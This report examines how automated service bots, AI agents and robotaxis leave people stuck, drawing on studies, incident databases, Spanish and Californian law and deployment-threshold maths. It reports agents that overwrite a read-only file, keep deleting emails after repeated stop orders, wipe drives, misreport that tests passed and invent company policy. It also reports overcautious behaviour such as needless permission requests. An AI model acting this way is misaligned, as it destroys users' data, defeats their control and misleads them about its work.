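*To Err Is Human(-oid)*, by Choi, Mattila and Bolton, also compared machines with one another, in this case robots that looked human and robots that looked like machines, but in one experiment a human employee stepped in. Participants watched animations or read stories about slow, inattentive service from a robot in a hotel or restaurant. The table shows their average satisfaction, with higher numbers meaning more satisfied.

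| What changed after the poor service | People in the experiment | Humanlike robot | Machine-like robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot apologised | 205 | 3.58 → 4.51 | 3.83 → 3.69 |
| The robot explained that there had been a power cut | 189 | 3.59 → 5.04 | 4.38 → 4.46 |
| The robot apologised, then an employee did too | 212 | 4.00 → 4.27 | 3.42 → 4.61 |

A robot's apology or explanation worked only if the robot looked human. The explanation also raised the share of people willing to return to the restaurant from 58% to 85%. For the machine-like robot, only the employee's apology made a significant difference. Choi and colleagues attribute this to warmth, which people expect from a robot with a face but don't believe in when it comes from a machine-like one.

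A chat window without a face resembles the machine-like robot in the experiment, so a bank might do better to have an employee apologise than to program its bot to say sorry. However, the employee in the experiment apologised without fixing anything, so the improvement came from sympathy. The experiment also had no equally slow and inattentive human receptionist, so it can't show whether customers would have forgiven a person sooner.

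### Where customers treat the two alike

The largest comparison, *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026), pooled 943 results from 327 studies of how 281,954 people reacted to robots, chatbots and algorithms compared with human staff. On a scale where 0 means no difference and −1 is the strongest possible preference for humans, the average was −.127, and −.122 for chatbots. Whether the agent was automated or human explains less than 2% of the variation in people's responses.

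People's opinion of the agent was clearly worse when it was automated (−.193), but their opinion of the company was only slightly worse (−.074). Their behaviour, such as choosing or buying, did not differ significantly. Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but end up buying from them as they would from a person.

The gap was also smaller when the outcome was bad for the customer. This result and Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's experiments on brands both go against the idea that people especially resent a bot's failures. Someone refused a loan may be nearly as unhappy when a bank clerk made the decision as when a machine did.

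A customer who is refused a loan can at least try another lender, though, while one caught in a doom loop gets no answer at all. Gelbrich and colleagues pooled studies that compared a bot with a human, so they could not measure the effect of having no human to turn to. Their finding on behaviour is also less certain for chatbots, because only 8 of the 261 chatbot results measured what customers did, too few to rule out a gap as large as the average one. The studies also end in June 2023, before most companies had bots built on large language models.

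Surveys since then mostly come from companies that sell something to customer service departments. In October 2025, Qualtrics, which makes software for tracking customers' opinions, published a survey it had run and paid for, covering more than 20,000 people in 14 countries. Nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service said they had got no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI in general.

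The consultancy Bain & Company says in *When Bots Say No, Customers Don’t Let Go* (2025) that a machine's answer often feels hollow when the problem is complex, and it recommends human agents assisted by AI. Bain advises companies on how to organise this, so its opinion counts for less than an independent study would. It distinguishes ordering cheques from resolving a complicated problem, as the CFPB did two years earlier.

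### Companies that brought people back

The clearest example of a company retreating from automated service that frustrated its customers predates today's chatbots. The Henn-na Hotel in Japan stopped using its in-room robot assistant, Churi, after guests complained, as Choi and colleagues recount. Churi mistook snoring for a request for help and repeatedly woke guests at night. It also interrupted conversations and got room service orders wrong, and the robot concierge at the front desk could not handle basic requests. Guests' confusion and annoyance explain most of the hotel's decision. Hotel guests can also complain to the management and go elsewhere next time, which many bank customers find harder.

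In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the first month, as much work as 700 full-time agents would do. By Klarna's account, customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents and came back about the same problem 25% less often. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost, which had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting human agents so that customers could always reach a person.

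Klarna kept the assistant and made it easier to reach a person, although the news spread as a story about AI failing. Its chief executive gave poor service as the reason for the change, but he didn't say how many customers had got stuck or left. Klarna was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had reason to reassure investors as well as customers. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before.

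In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union challenged the cuts and said that calls were increasing, with the bank offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it still needed the jobs, and let the staff keep them. The rise in calls might mean that customers could not get what they needed from the bot, but people may also call more for other reasons, and it was the union that forced the bank to reverse the cuts.

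Automation has lasted at Bank of America, whose assistant Erica has handled a billion interactions, and at Expedia, where it made flight changes faster. In both cases the bot handles routine requests that it can complete without an employee's authorisation. But a bank may keep its bot for the savings, and many customers will put up with it because moving their account is a nuisance. A bot's survival is therefore weaker evidence of acceptance in banking than in hotels.

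### Laws that give access to a person

Spain enacted a right to human customer service in December 2025 with *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025). The law took effect on 28 December, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt their services (KPMG, 2026). It applies to providers of basic services and to large companies above certain thresholds, unless their industry has its own rules (Cuatrecasas, *Publicación de la Ley de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, 2025).

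Companies may no longer rely on answering machines or similar systems as their only customer service, according to another law firm's guide, Clifford Chance's *Los servicios de atención al cliente* (2026). A customer on the phone can ask for a person, and on average the company must provide one within three minutes in at least 95% of cases. Customers unhappy with how the employee dealt with them can ask for a supervisor. This helps against doom loops that involve people, because a supervisor is more likely to have the authority to change something.

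A company can meet the 95% rule and still fail everyone who asks for a person on a given day. Suppose it gets 1,000 such requests every day and answers all of them in time for 29 days, but on the 30th its systems break down and nobody gets through. It has still answered 96.7% of the month's requests in time, which is within the limit if the average covers a month. Most people need help when something has broken, and that is when a company can fail them all at once, much as Waymo's hotline did in the San Francisco blackout.

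According to KPMG's summary, the law defines a customer as someone who has bought something, signed a contract or received a personal commercial offer. The American who got a debt notice from a company where they had no account might not qualify, and a driver stuck behind someone else's robotaxi would not.

An answering machine doesn't injure anyone, so Spain's law is good evidence that legislators will restrict automation just because it leaves people stuck. It is weaker evidence that they are hostile to AI agents, because recorded phone menus annoyed people long before chatbots, and the law lets companies keep using bots as long as a person is also available.

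The European Union grants a narrower right. Under a 2023 directive on financial services sold at a distance, which has applied since 19 June 2026, a consumer dealing with a chatbot or similar online tool can ask for a human before signing a contract, but afterward only in justified cases. This helps someone choosing a loan more than someone disputing a charge on it, and the CFPB's report was mostly about people disputing charges.

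In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced in August 2024 that it would write a rule letting bank customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but it had not proposed one when the presidency changed hands. In July 2025, Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which would require companies to tell callers when they are using AI and to transfer them to a human in the US on request. The bill is also meant to protect call center jobs, so support for it doesn't show how many people want it because a bot kept them from reaching a person. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless both houses pass it.

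## Chatbots and software agents that fail at delegated work

Software agents run on the same kind of large language model as chatbots, but besides answering questions they can edit files, send messages and spend money. People now give these agents access to their files, email and calendars, describe a job in ordinary language, and often turn to something else while the agent works. The agents very rarely injure anyone, so the closest equivalent to an injury is a loss that nobody can reverse, such as a deleted folder of family photographs.

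### How an agent leaves its user stuck

A software agent can get stuck while still running. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, a Microsoft Research study, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) turned real complaints from Reddit into short scenarios. In one, a user asks an agent to add four languages to an app and goes to get coffee. Twenty minutes later the agent still appears to be thinking, and no file has changed. Interrupting and resuming it makes no difference. After half an hour the agent has used up the user's daily allowance, so the user can't try again that day.

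Another agent spends a couple of hours converting a website into a phone app, then announces that the work is complete. When the user runs the app, some screens don't work and core features are missing.

In other cases the user can't see what the agent is doing. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to clean up a desktop. The user couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

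People can also have trouble taking a task back from an agent. A director at Meta who works on AI alignment, making AI do what people intend, watched an agent called OpenClaw start mass-deleting her Gmail inbox. It continued after she repeatedly told it to stop from her phone. She had to get to her computer to shut it down, and by then she had lost more than 200 emails.

Many failures like the first two don't become helplessness failures. A user who notices the loop, stops it and does the job by hand has lost time and perhaps money, but can go on. The user is helpless only if they can't tell what the agent is doing, can't stop it, or can't undo its changes.

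### What people complain about and what they have met

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to pick out posts in which an agent had handled a job in a way its user did not expect. They left out service outages, general complaints and jobs the agent was not capable of doing. This gave 4,367 posts describing 6,623 failures, which they sorted into 23 categories. Checked against human judgement, the language model was usually right when it flagged a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures.

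Continuing to run without making progress was the most reported failure, with 1,017 cases, or 15.4%. Ignoring an explicit instruction came next at 13.0%, followed by departing from the agreed plan (11.5%) and giving a false account of what the agent had done (10.3%). Stopping early made up 4.5%, which together with running on accounts for about a fifth of the complaints.

Complaints about instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% of the total over the 18 months. The share of complaints about running on, stopping early and wasting resources grew by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that people give longer jobs to agents that follow instructions better, which leaves more room for waste. If so, as agents improve, a larger share of their failures may be ones that leave people waiting.

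These shares describe what people post about, which may differ a lot from what they experience. In July and August 2026 the researchers surveyed 73 people who used agents often, nearly half of them software engineers. Each participant read scenarios for five of the categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them.

| What the agent does | Share of Reddit reports | Raters who had met it |
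|---|---|---|
| Gives in to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Answers criticism with flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Sounds surer than it should | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Runs on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Bypasses security controls | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Passes a check without doing the job | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Exposes private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

The Reddit and survey rankings of the 23 categories were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). Participants' unprompted memories were also a poor guide. Before seeing any scenarios, they described something that had gone wrong for them, but only 36 of the 73 gave a specific failure. None mentioned flattery, although most of those who later read about it had experienced it.

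Continuing to run without making progress is a common failure by both measures, so it is a good candidate to support the version of the claim about total damage, that frequent small failures do more overall than rare serious ones. But with 17 raters, the true share of users who have experienced it could easily be well above or below two in three.

### Which failures put people off

Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how serious each failure was and how likely they would be to delegate similar tasks afterwards. Bypassing security controls averaged 4.24 for seriousness and exposing private information averaged 4.14, while stopping early averaged 2.35 and needlessly asking for permission averaged 1.93. Running on without progress did not stand out as especially serious or especially minor.

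Of all the failures, bypassing security also most deterred people from delegating again. Their willingness averaged 2.14 after it, about 0.9 points lower than after the other failures. In one scenario, a user tells an agent that a folder is read-only and asks it to propose a change without making it. The agent replies "ok", gives itself permission to write to the file and overwrites it. The user is put off by the unauthorized action, not by being stranded. This counts against the per-event version of the claim, that one failure that strands a person reduces goodwill more than one that harms them.

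Stalls may still reduce willingness more in total than bypasses do. Eleven of 17 raters had met a stall, where an agent ran on without progress, and five had met a bypass. If each of them had met it once, bypasses would do more total damage only if one bypass reduced willingness more than 2.2 times as much as one stall. People may well have met many stalls for each bypass, which would raise that figure. The survey can't settle this because nobody rated their willingness before a failure.

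Of the participants' 365 ratings, 187 were about failures they had lived through. People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious, and were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again, than people who thought the same failure plausible but had never experienced it. This is the result that fits the claim least well, and Mittal and colleagues connect it with the description–experience gap. The two groups also answered somewhat different questions, because people with experience rated their own latest case, which may have been mild, while the others rated an imagined one.

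Experienced users also knew what to do when an agent failed. One participant, whose agent had changed more than it should have, looked through the changes, discarded them all and made the fix by hand. That participant then began to spell out limits in advance and to check every change before accepting it. Another also had to discard the agent's work, and now limits the time and number of attempts. Both said they would delegate again, which fits the idea from research on helplessness that people keep trying when they have learned that their own actions work.

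Software developers' reactions to agent failures may not carry over to other users, because developers keep past versions of their code and can usually undo what an agent did. Someone whose agent has tidied the family photographs may have no earlier version to restore.

### Incident counts and the sessions behind them

Wang and colleagues studied failures serious or odd enough to reach the public record. They selected 695 of 3,754 entries in two public databases of AI incidents, choosing those in which something broke down between an AI agent and the people using or encountering it. They used the word "agent" broadly, so the cases range from chatbots and smart speakers to Tesla's Autopilot, and a few involve deaths. The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could count under several.

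In 42 incidents, including the Gmail deletion, someone tried and failed to stop the agent or hand the problem to a human. In another of these, an Australian telecoms company's bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Most of the 42 involved agents that did little on their own. Users of Replika, a companion chatbot, reported that it continued its sexual advances after they rejected them.

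Another 42 incidents had no effective repair. Google's coding agent Antigravity was clearing temporary files for one project when it deleted the user's whole drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Another agent, exploring a gym's booking system, removed a different member from a waiting list and could not restore the place. That member was in much the same position as a driver stuck behind someone else's robotaxi, unable to switch the agent off or complain to a company that expected to hear from them.

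Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control mostly did so by means outside the agent. They used a second device or asked an administrator, and in one case the police unplugged a speaker that was blasting music in an empty German flat at 2am. Users often had no option between letting the agent run and switching it off.

It would be a mistake to read 42 in 695 as a failure rate of 6%. The databases list failures and leave out the tasks that went well, and they include only the failures somebody reported:

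recorded incidents = tasks × failure rate × chance that a failure gets recorded

| Invented example, one million tasks | Failures | Chance of being recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stalls | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| Agent destroys data | 20 | 1 in 2 | 10 |

In this example, stalls are a thousand times more common than destroyed data, yet the record holds five times as many cases of destroyed data. Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe only the public record, which probably favours severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news. They also checked a sample of 280 database entries that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study.

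In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined logs of 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. They found 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 90.5% of these episodes, the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.4% caused easily reversed damage, and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse.

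That works out at about 1,300 breakdowns that only wasted effort and reduced trust for every one that did lasting damage. If each minor breakdown reduced goodwill a little, together they would reduce it more than the damaging ones, unless each damaging one had more than 1,300 times the effect. The ratio is rough, because a language model sorted the episodes by severity and its ratings matched those of human experts only 64% of the time. Few of the minor breakdowns were helplessness failures, since the developer could object and try again. But after a session with a breakdown, the next session in the same project had a 52% chance of having one too, compared with 34% after a session without one.

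In 22.6% of the episodes in the logs, the agent misreported its own work, for example by saying that tests had passed when they hadn't. This share grew over time, even though breakdowns became less frequent overall. A developer who can run the app will find out quickly, but someone who asked for a summary of a contract might not.

### Staying after a serious failure

Some people keep using AI after failures that would seem good reason to stop. Researchers at Google and its unit Jigsaw, working with a consultancy, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025 (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*). They collected diaries of AI use, interviewed people for about two hours in their homes and offices, and spoke to 12 of them again.

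Rhonda, a business owner in her thirties, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She was angry but never considered giving up the chatbot. She credited it with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, and said it had raised her from 60% of her potential to over 80%. Sal, a medical student, got investment advice from a chatbot that was based on an invented figure, which he noticed only after a long exchange. He said this couldn't break his trust because he had never had any.

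Beacock and colleagues conclude that people weigh a chatbot's errors against what it lets them do, and often decide that the gains matter more. Most of their participants described such gains, from getting on better with colleagues to understanding a child's autism services. Rhonda considered one failure minor compared with the many things the chatbot had helped her do. The participants who kept bidding to use a diagram tool after watching it fail may have reasoned similarly, though with far less at stake.

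People in the study who got stuck reacted in different ways. Lila often went round in circles revising work emails with ChatGPT, then berated herself for the wasted time. She saw its drafts as proof of her own shortcomings. Research on helplessness links such internal, lasting explanations to giving up, yet she was still using ChatGPT. Teddy, a salesman, kept using chatbots but moved one job from ChatGPT to a rival, DeepSeek, after ChatGPT "got stuck in a groove". DeepSeek solved the problem at once.

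This is strong evidence that an injury-free failure need not drive a person away, and it counts against the per-event version of the claim. The evidence is weaker for ordinary users, because the participants already used a chatbot every day when they were recruited, and the gains are their own estimates. The largest gains came from people with unstable lives and little support, such as Angela, who had come to treat her chatbot as a replacement for her best friend. People with few alternatives may stay through failures that would make others leave. Most participants were also using chatbots that answered questions, and a bad answer is easier to recover from than a wiped drive.

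### The people who left

*Examining discontinuance of AI-mediated informal digital learning of English* (2026), a study of university students, notes that people who quit have direct experience to judge by. Their reasons therefore matter more to the claim about strandings than those of people who refused to try. However, researchers are least likely to meet people who quit. Mittal and colleagues recruited frequent users, Beacock and colleagues recruited daily users, and the coding logs cover only developers who took part in the sessions.

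*Beyond the Hype* (Joy, Sheehan and Ammari, 2025) reports on interviews conducted in 2024 with nine early buyers of AI assistants such as the Rabbit R1, a handheld device that was supposed to order food and book rides by itself. Participants had to own a device or hold a subscription, and the paper acknowledges that people who had returned or cancelled theirs may have had worse experiences. One participant, who owned two devices, had returned his Humane AI Pin because its projected display kept failing in bright light. Another was looking forward to a class-action lawsuit over the Rabbit. The most satisfied participants no longer expected an all-purpose assistant. An emergency nurse settled on using the Rabbit to record his encounters with patients and had ChatGPT turn the recordings into draft notes, much as owners of smart speakers go back to setting timers.

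The news occasionally covers people who stop using a product after its AI agent fails. When customers of the coding company Cursor asked about a login fault, a support bot signing itself "Sam" replied that it was expected behaviour under a policy that did not exist. Customers took this for an official statement, and according to Wang and colleagues, public complaints and reports of cancelled subscriptions followed. The false reply confused customers without injuring them, and some reportedly left, although nobody counted the cancellations.

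A rough calculation shows how many missing quitters it would take to undo the finding that experience makes people more willing to delegate. The averages that Mittal and colleagues published imply that people who had lived through a failure rated their willingness at about 3.4 out of 5, and people who only thought it plausible at about 2.6. Suppose that everyone who quit after such a failure would have answered 1, and that they make up a share *q* of all the people who met it. The true average would then be

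3.4 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q*

which falls to 2.6 when *q* is one third. So if one in three people who met a failure had given up delegating, experience would no longer look reassuring, and with more quitters than that it would look off-putting. One in three seems high for an agent that stopped early. It's easier to believe of an agent that wiped a drive, and if quitting is concentrated among people who suffered losses like that, then counting the quitters would weaken the claim about strandings.

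Company records can show who stops using an agent as well as who starts. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's engineers after the company introduced Copilot CLI, an agent that developers run by typing commands. They knew who could have tried it, who did, and who kept using it, defined as being active on at least 5 of the first 14 days. Engineers who already used Copilot inside their code editor were more likely to try the new agent, but their odds of staying with it were 12–15% lower than other engineers' odds. The researchers think this is because they had a familiar tool to fall back on. If so, whether people leave depends partly on how easy it is, as with smart speakers and banks, and some of these engineers may have quit an agent that had never failed them.

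Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not examine how quitting related to failures. Microsoft could do so by matching its usage records with failure logs and comparing how soon engineers quit after a stall, after losing work, and when neither had happened.

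## What this means for deciding when a system may be deployed

A deployment threshold is how well a system must perform before a company may put it into use. For driverless cars, the debate over thresholds has mostly been about injuries and deaths. The best-known estimate in that debate comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, who asked whether it is better to allow the cars on the road early or to wait until they are nearly perfect.

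RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of 500 modeled scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, improve as they drive more miles, and are about 90% safer by 2035. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. By 2070, the early cars have saved 1.1 million American lives and the late ones 580,000, so each year of delay leads to about 26,000 more deaths on average. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios.

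Both scenarios assume that wary buyers will come to accept the cars as they find them convenient and familiar, and that a short run of trouble on the roads won't change their minds. Kalra knew this was a weakness and warned that a backlash against a single crash could halt the industry even if the car was relatively safe. She thought the right moment to deploy probably lay somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". The Wuhan stoppage caused no reported injuries but still led to a halt of this kind, though only a partial one that lasted about three months.

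### How much safer people want machines to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, tried to measure how much risk the public would accept. They showed 499 people in China a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and had some judge them as risks of human driving and others as risks of self-driving cars. For the same share of people to accept them, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human driving.

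In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, Liu said that a single survey was not conclusive. For *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent then asked 549 people in South Korea the same questions. The table shows how many times safer the self-driving cars had to be.

| Type of crash | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
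| Damages property only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injures someone | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Kills someone | 5.5 | 4.7 |

People held self-driving cars to a stricter standard even when nobody got hurt. They might do the same when a car strands someone, but the researchers didn't ask about that.

These ratios would make a poor legal limit, because people put up with far more risk than they say they accept. Half of the South Koreans said they would accept human driving only if its death rate were about an eighth of what it is, yet people there still drive. Liu and colleagues also told 292 Chinese students that either a taxi driver or a self-driving car had the average safety record of human drivers. The students accepted less risk from the car because they trusted it less, and their greater fear of it did not explain the difference. If lower trust does lead to stricter standards, a long stranding that damages trust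 could raise the level of safety that people demand, though nobody has tested this.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found similarly extreme demands in three studies with 4,566 people. One reason was that most people think they drive better than average, so a car that drives better than the average driver doesn't seem to drive better than they do. The researchers suggested that advocates of driverless cars may be wrong to emphasize safety so much.

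Waymo's 81% reduction in crashes would make its cars about five times as safe as human drivers, which roughly meets the standard in the Chinese and Korean surveys. Many Americans are still uncomfortable with the cars, perhaps because they want more safety than that, don't believe the figure, or object to something other than crashes. An injury threshold would address only the first of these reasons.

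In medicine the gap between the standards people set for humans and for AI is smaller. On its first day reading knee X-rays for osteoarthritis at a Copenhagen hospital, an algorithm got the first patient wrong. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, then polled the radiology department, from doctors to secretaries, on how often such mistakes would be acceptable. On average, the 44 people whose answers they kept accepted an error rate of 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

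In earlier tests, the algorithm had been wrong 13% of the time and human readers 10–14% of the time. A limit of 6.8% would therefore rule out both the algorithm and the people it was meant to relieve. The limit came from an informal phone poll in one department. But Lenskjold and colleagues also ask whether a slightly less accurate machine might be worth having if it eased the workload, which can't be judged from an error rate.

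In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients with this disease, which damages the centre of the retina, cared most about the error rate and about having a second reader check the result. They cared little whether a human or an AI made the decision, or which of the two did the checking.

Another approach is to ask when a system is worse than none. Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled studies of people using imperfect automated alarms and diagnostic aids, and found that below about 70% reliability people did worse with the aid than without it. That threshold won't suit every task, because a voice assistant is worth using for timers at a much lower success rate than for payments. The people in those studies could also ignore the aid and do the job themselves, which a robotaxi passenger can't.

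### When a machine should stop

A car that stops at the slightest uncertainty will rarely hit anyone. A company judged only on injuries therefore has good reason to make its cars stop too often.

Suppose a car can't tell whether the way ahead is clear. If it drives on, it will hurt someone with probability *p*, at a cost of *H*. If it stops, it strands its passenger and blocks the road, at a cost of *S*. Driving on costs *p* × *H* on average, so the car should stop if that is more than *S*, or in other words if

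*p* > *S* / *H*

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out this kind of rule decades ago for machines that read printed characters and had a reject option, meaning they could leave an unclear character unidentified.

If hurting someone is 1,000 times as bad as stopping, the car should stop when the chance of harm is above 0.1%. If stopping is counted as ten times worse, the cut-off rises to 1%. The table applies these cut-offs to an invented fleet with 10,000 uncertain cases a year. The chance of harm is 0.05% in 9,000 of them, 0.5% in 900, and 5% in 100.

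| The car stops if the chance of harm is above | Strandings | Injuries | Total cost if a stop costs 1 | Total cost if a stop costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4.5 | **5,500** | 14,500 |
| 1% | 100 | 9 | 9,100 | **10,000** |
| (It never stops) | 0 | 14 | 14,000 | 14,000 |

A company that ignores the harm done by stopping will choose the top row, because it has the fewest injuries. Lowering the cut-off from 1% to 0.1% prevents 4.5 injuries and causes 900 more strandings, or 200 per injury prevented. Lowering it to zero prevents another 4.5 injuries but causes 9,000 more strandings, or 2,000 per injury prevented. Whether either reduction is worthwhile depends on *H* / *S*, the number of strandings that are as bad as one injury.

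Human drivers trade the risk of injury against inconvenience whenever they cross a junction with dead traffic lights instead of waiting for the power to come back, though many people will dislike making that trade at all.

The formula also assumes that stopping is safe, which it isn't in a fast lane. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. In Wuhan, other vehicles hit some cars that had stopped. If stopping has a chance *q* of hurting someone, the cut-off becomes *S* / *H* + *q*. If *q* is 0.5%, the 1% cut-off rises to 1.5%.

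A stop is also worse the longer it lasts. If every minute counts equally, a stop that takes remote staff ten minutes to clear is ten times as bad as one they clear in one minute. The same car at the same junction should therefore stop less readily when help is slow.

Waymo reached a similar conclusion after the San Francisco blackout. Its attorney Allison Drutchas told a federal safety forum that the cars' requests for remote guidance, normally a safeguard, had been counterproductive that night. According to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles*, she said the company had learned to identify places and times when the car should rely on its own assessment and proceed without an answer.

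This works only if the car estimates the danger correctly. If its estimates are half the true chance of harm, a 1% cut-off is really a 2% cut-off. Its estimates are probably worst in unusual conditions such as blackouts and floods, when help is also slowest.

For software agents, the equivalent of stopping is asking the user. An agent that is about to delete a folder of photographs could do great harm, so it should nearly always ask if the user is at the keyboard and can answer in a few seconds. Mittal and colleagues surveyed frequent agent users, who rated needless requests for permission as one of the least serious failures. If the user has gone out for the afternoon, waiting for an answer may delay the job by hours, and it could be better for the agent to leave the folder alone and carry on with the rest.

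Caution causes fewer problems when help arrives quickly. A customer-service bot can refuse to guess with little downside if an employee is available to take over. If nobody is, refusing leaves the customer stuck, and the company has a reason to let the bot guess.

### How many rides it takes to find out

Waymo provides roughly 500,000 rides a week. At that volume, one stranding per 10,000 rides would mean 50 strandings a week, and one per 1,000 would mean 500. Someone who takes 100 rides a year would have about a 1% chance of being stranded that year at the lower rate and about a 10% chance at the higher one.

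Measuring such rates takes relatively little data. If each ride has a probability *r* of ending in a stranding, the chance of *n* rides in a row without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of 30,000 rides without a stranding is about 5%, so a company that completes that many without one can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of rides needed without a stranding is about 3 / *r*.

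| Invented target | Clean rides needed | Time at 500,000 rides a week |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 stranding per 1,000 rides | 3,000 | 1 hour |
| Under 1 stranding per 10,000 rides | 30,000 | 10 hours |
| Under 1 injury per million rides | 3 million | 6 weeks |
| Under 1 death per 20 million rides | 60 million | more than 2 years |

A newcomer with 1,000 rides a day could finish the 30,000-ride test in a month but would need more than eight years for the injury test. It could therefore show that it rarely strands people years before it could show that it rarely injures them.

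A test that allows no strandings would often fail a good service, though. A service whose true stranding rate was 1 in 20,000 rides, half the target rate, would complete 30,000 rides without a stranding only about 22% of the time. A regulator could instead run a longer test and allow a few failures. For example, up to four strandings in 100,000 rides would support the same conclusion.

California requires most autonomous vehicle companies to test for at least 50,000 miles before they apply to run a commercial service, according to the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* (2025). If a company drove those miles without a stranding, the rule of three would put its stranding rate below about one per 17,000 miles, with 95% confidence. With an average ride of five miles, that limit is one stranding per 3,300 rides, which could still mean 150 strandings a week at Waymo's scale. The test would provide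 almost no evidence about the rate of deaths.

None of these tests would detect the risk of a fleet-wide stoppage. The rule of three assumes that rides fail independently, but in Wuhan more than 100 cars stopped on the same evening. If a fleet fails in this way about once a year, a 30-day test has a 92% chance of missing it.

Such days don't show up in annual averages either. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during the San Francisco blackout. Even if every stop counted as a stranding, that would be only about one for every 16,000 rides in a year of 26 million. A company could have a night like that every year and still meet a limit of one stranding per 10,000 rides, provided it had few other strandings.

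Testing how a fleet copes when everything fails at once requires causing the failures on purpose. A company could cut the connection to some of its cars on a closed course, or send its remote staff as many requests as they would get in a citywide blackout and time their responses. Since the blackout, San Francisco's supervisors have asked Waymo and the city's agencies to work on emergency plans with SFCTA, which shares a federal grant for this work with its counterpart in Contra Costa County. Drills like these would fit into those plans.

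### What California already requires

California has come closest to including strandings in its rules. An early version of a 2024 bill, AB 1777, would have required companies to tell the state every quarter how often their cars stopped automatically on public roads, according to the office of its sponsor (Office of Assemblymember Ting, 2024). The later text, California Legislature's *CA AB1777*, mainly sets out duties related to emergency crews. It requires companies to run an emergency phone line, put a two-way voice link in each car, and direct their cars away from an area when officials ask.

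California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted regulations containing these duties on 28 April 2026, and they took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The rules require staff to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds and to understand the car's situation. A company must also be able to move the car as an emergency official directs, or let the official move it. After an official sends a message to avoid an area, the company has two minutes to instruct its fleet. The 30-second duty applies whenever the cars are on the road, so a company can't offset one bad day with 29 good ones, as it might under Spain's customer-service law.

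The company must provide two-way communication with passengers in case something goes wrong, but the rule sets no time limit for answering them. A passenger could wait an hour for a response, while a firefighter could get one from the same car in half a minute.

The same rules also set the conditions for starting a service. The department must approve an application if it is complete and the company's testing shows that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". Companies have to report how often their cars got stuck in the previous 12 months, but the rules for commercial service set no maximum.

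The count is also narrow. The department defines a "vehicle immobilization" as a stop in an active traffic lane after which a person has to retrieve or drive the car. Only about 64 of the 1,593 long stops in the San Francisco blackout seem to meet this definition, because in the rest the car drove on by itself. The count would also leave out a car that pulls into a side street and leaves its passenger there, or one that drives in circles, as Mike Johns' Waymo did.

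Companies must give more detail about the stops that do count. On the report form in the California DMV's testing rules, which commercial services also use, they must state how many minutes passed before a human drove the car and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, but not whether anyone was inside. They must also state whether several of their cars were stuck within 50 metres of each other, which should help reveal a fleet-wide stoppage.

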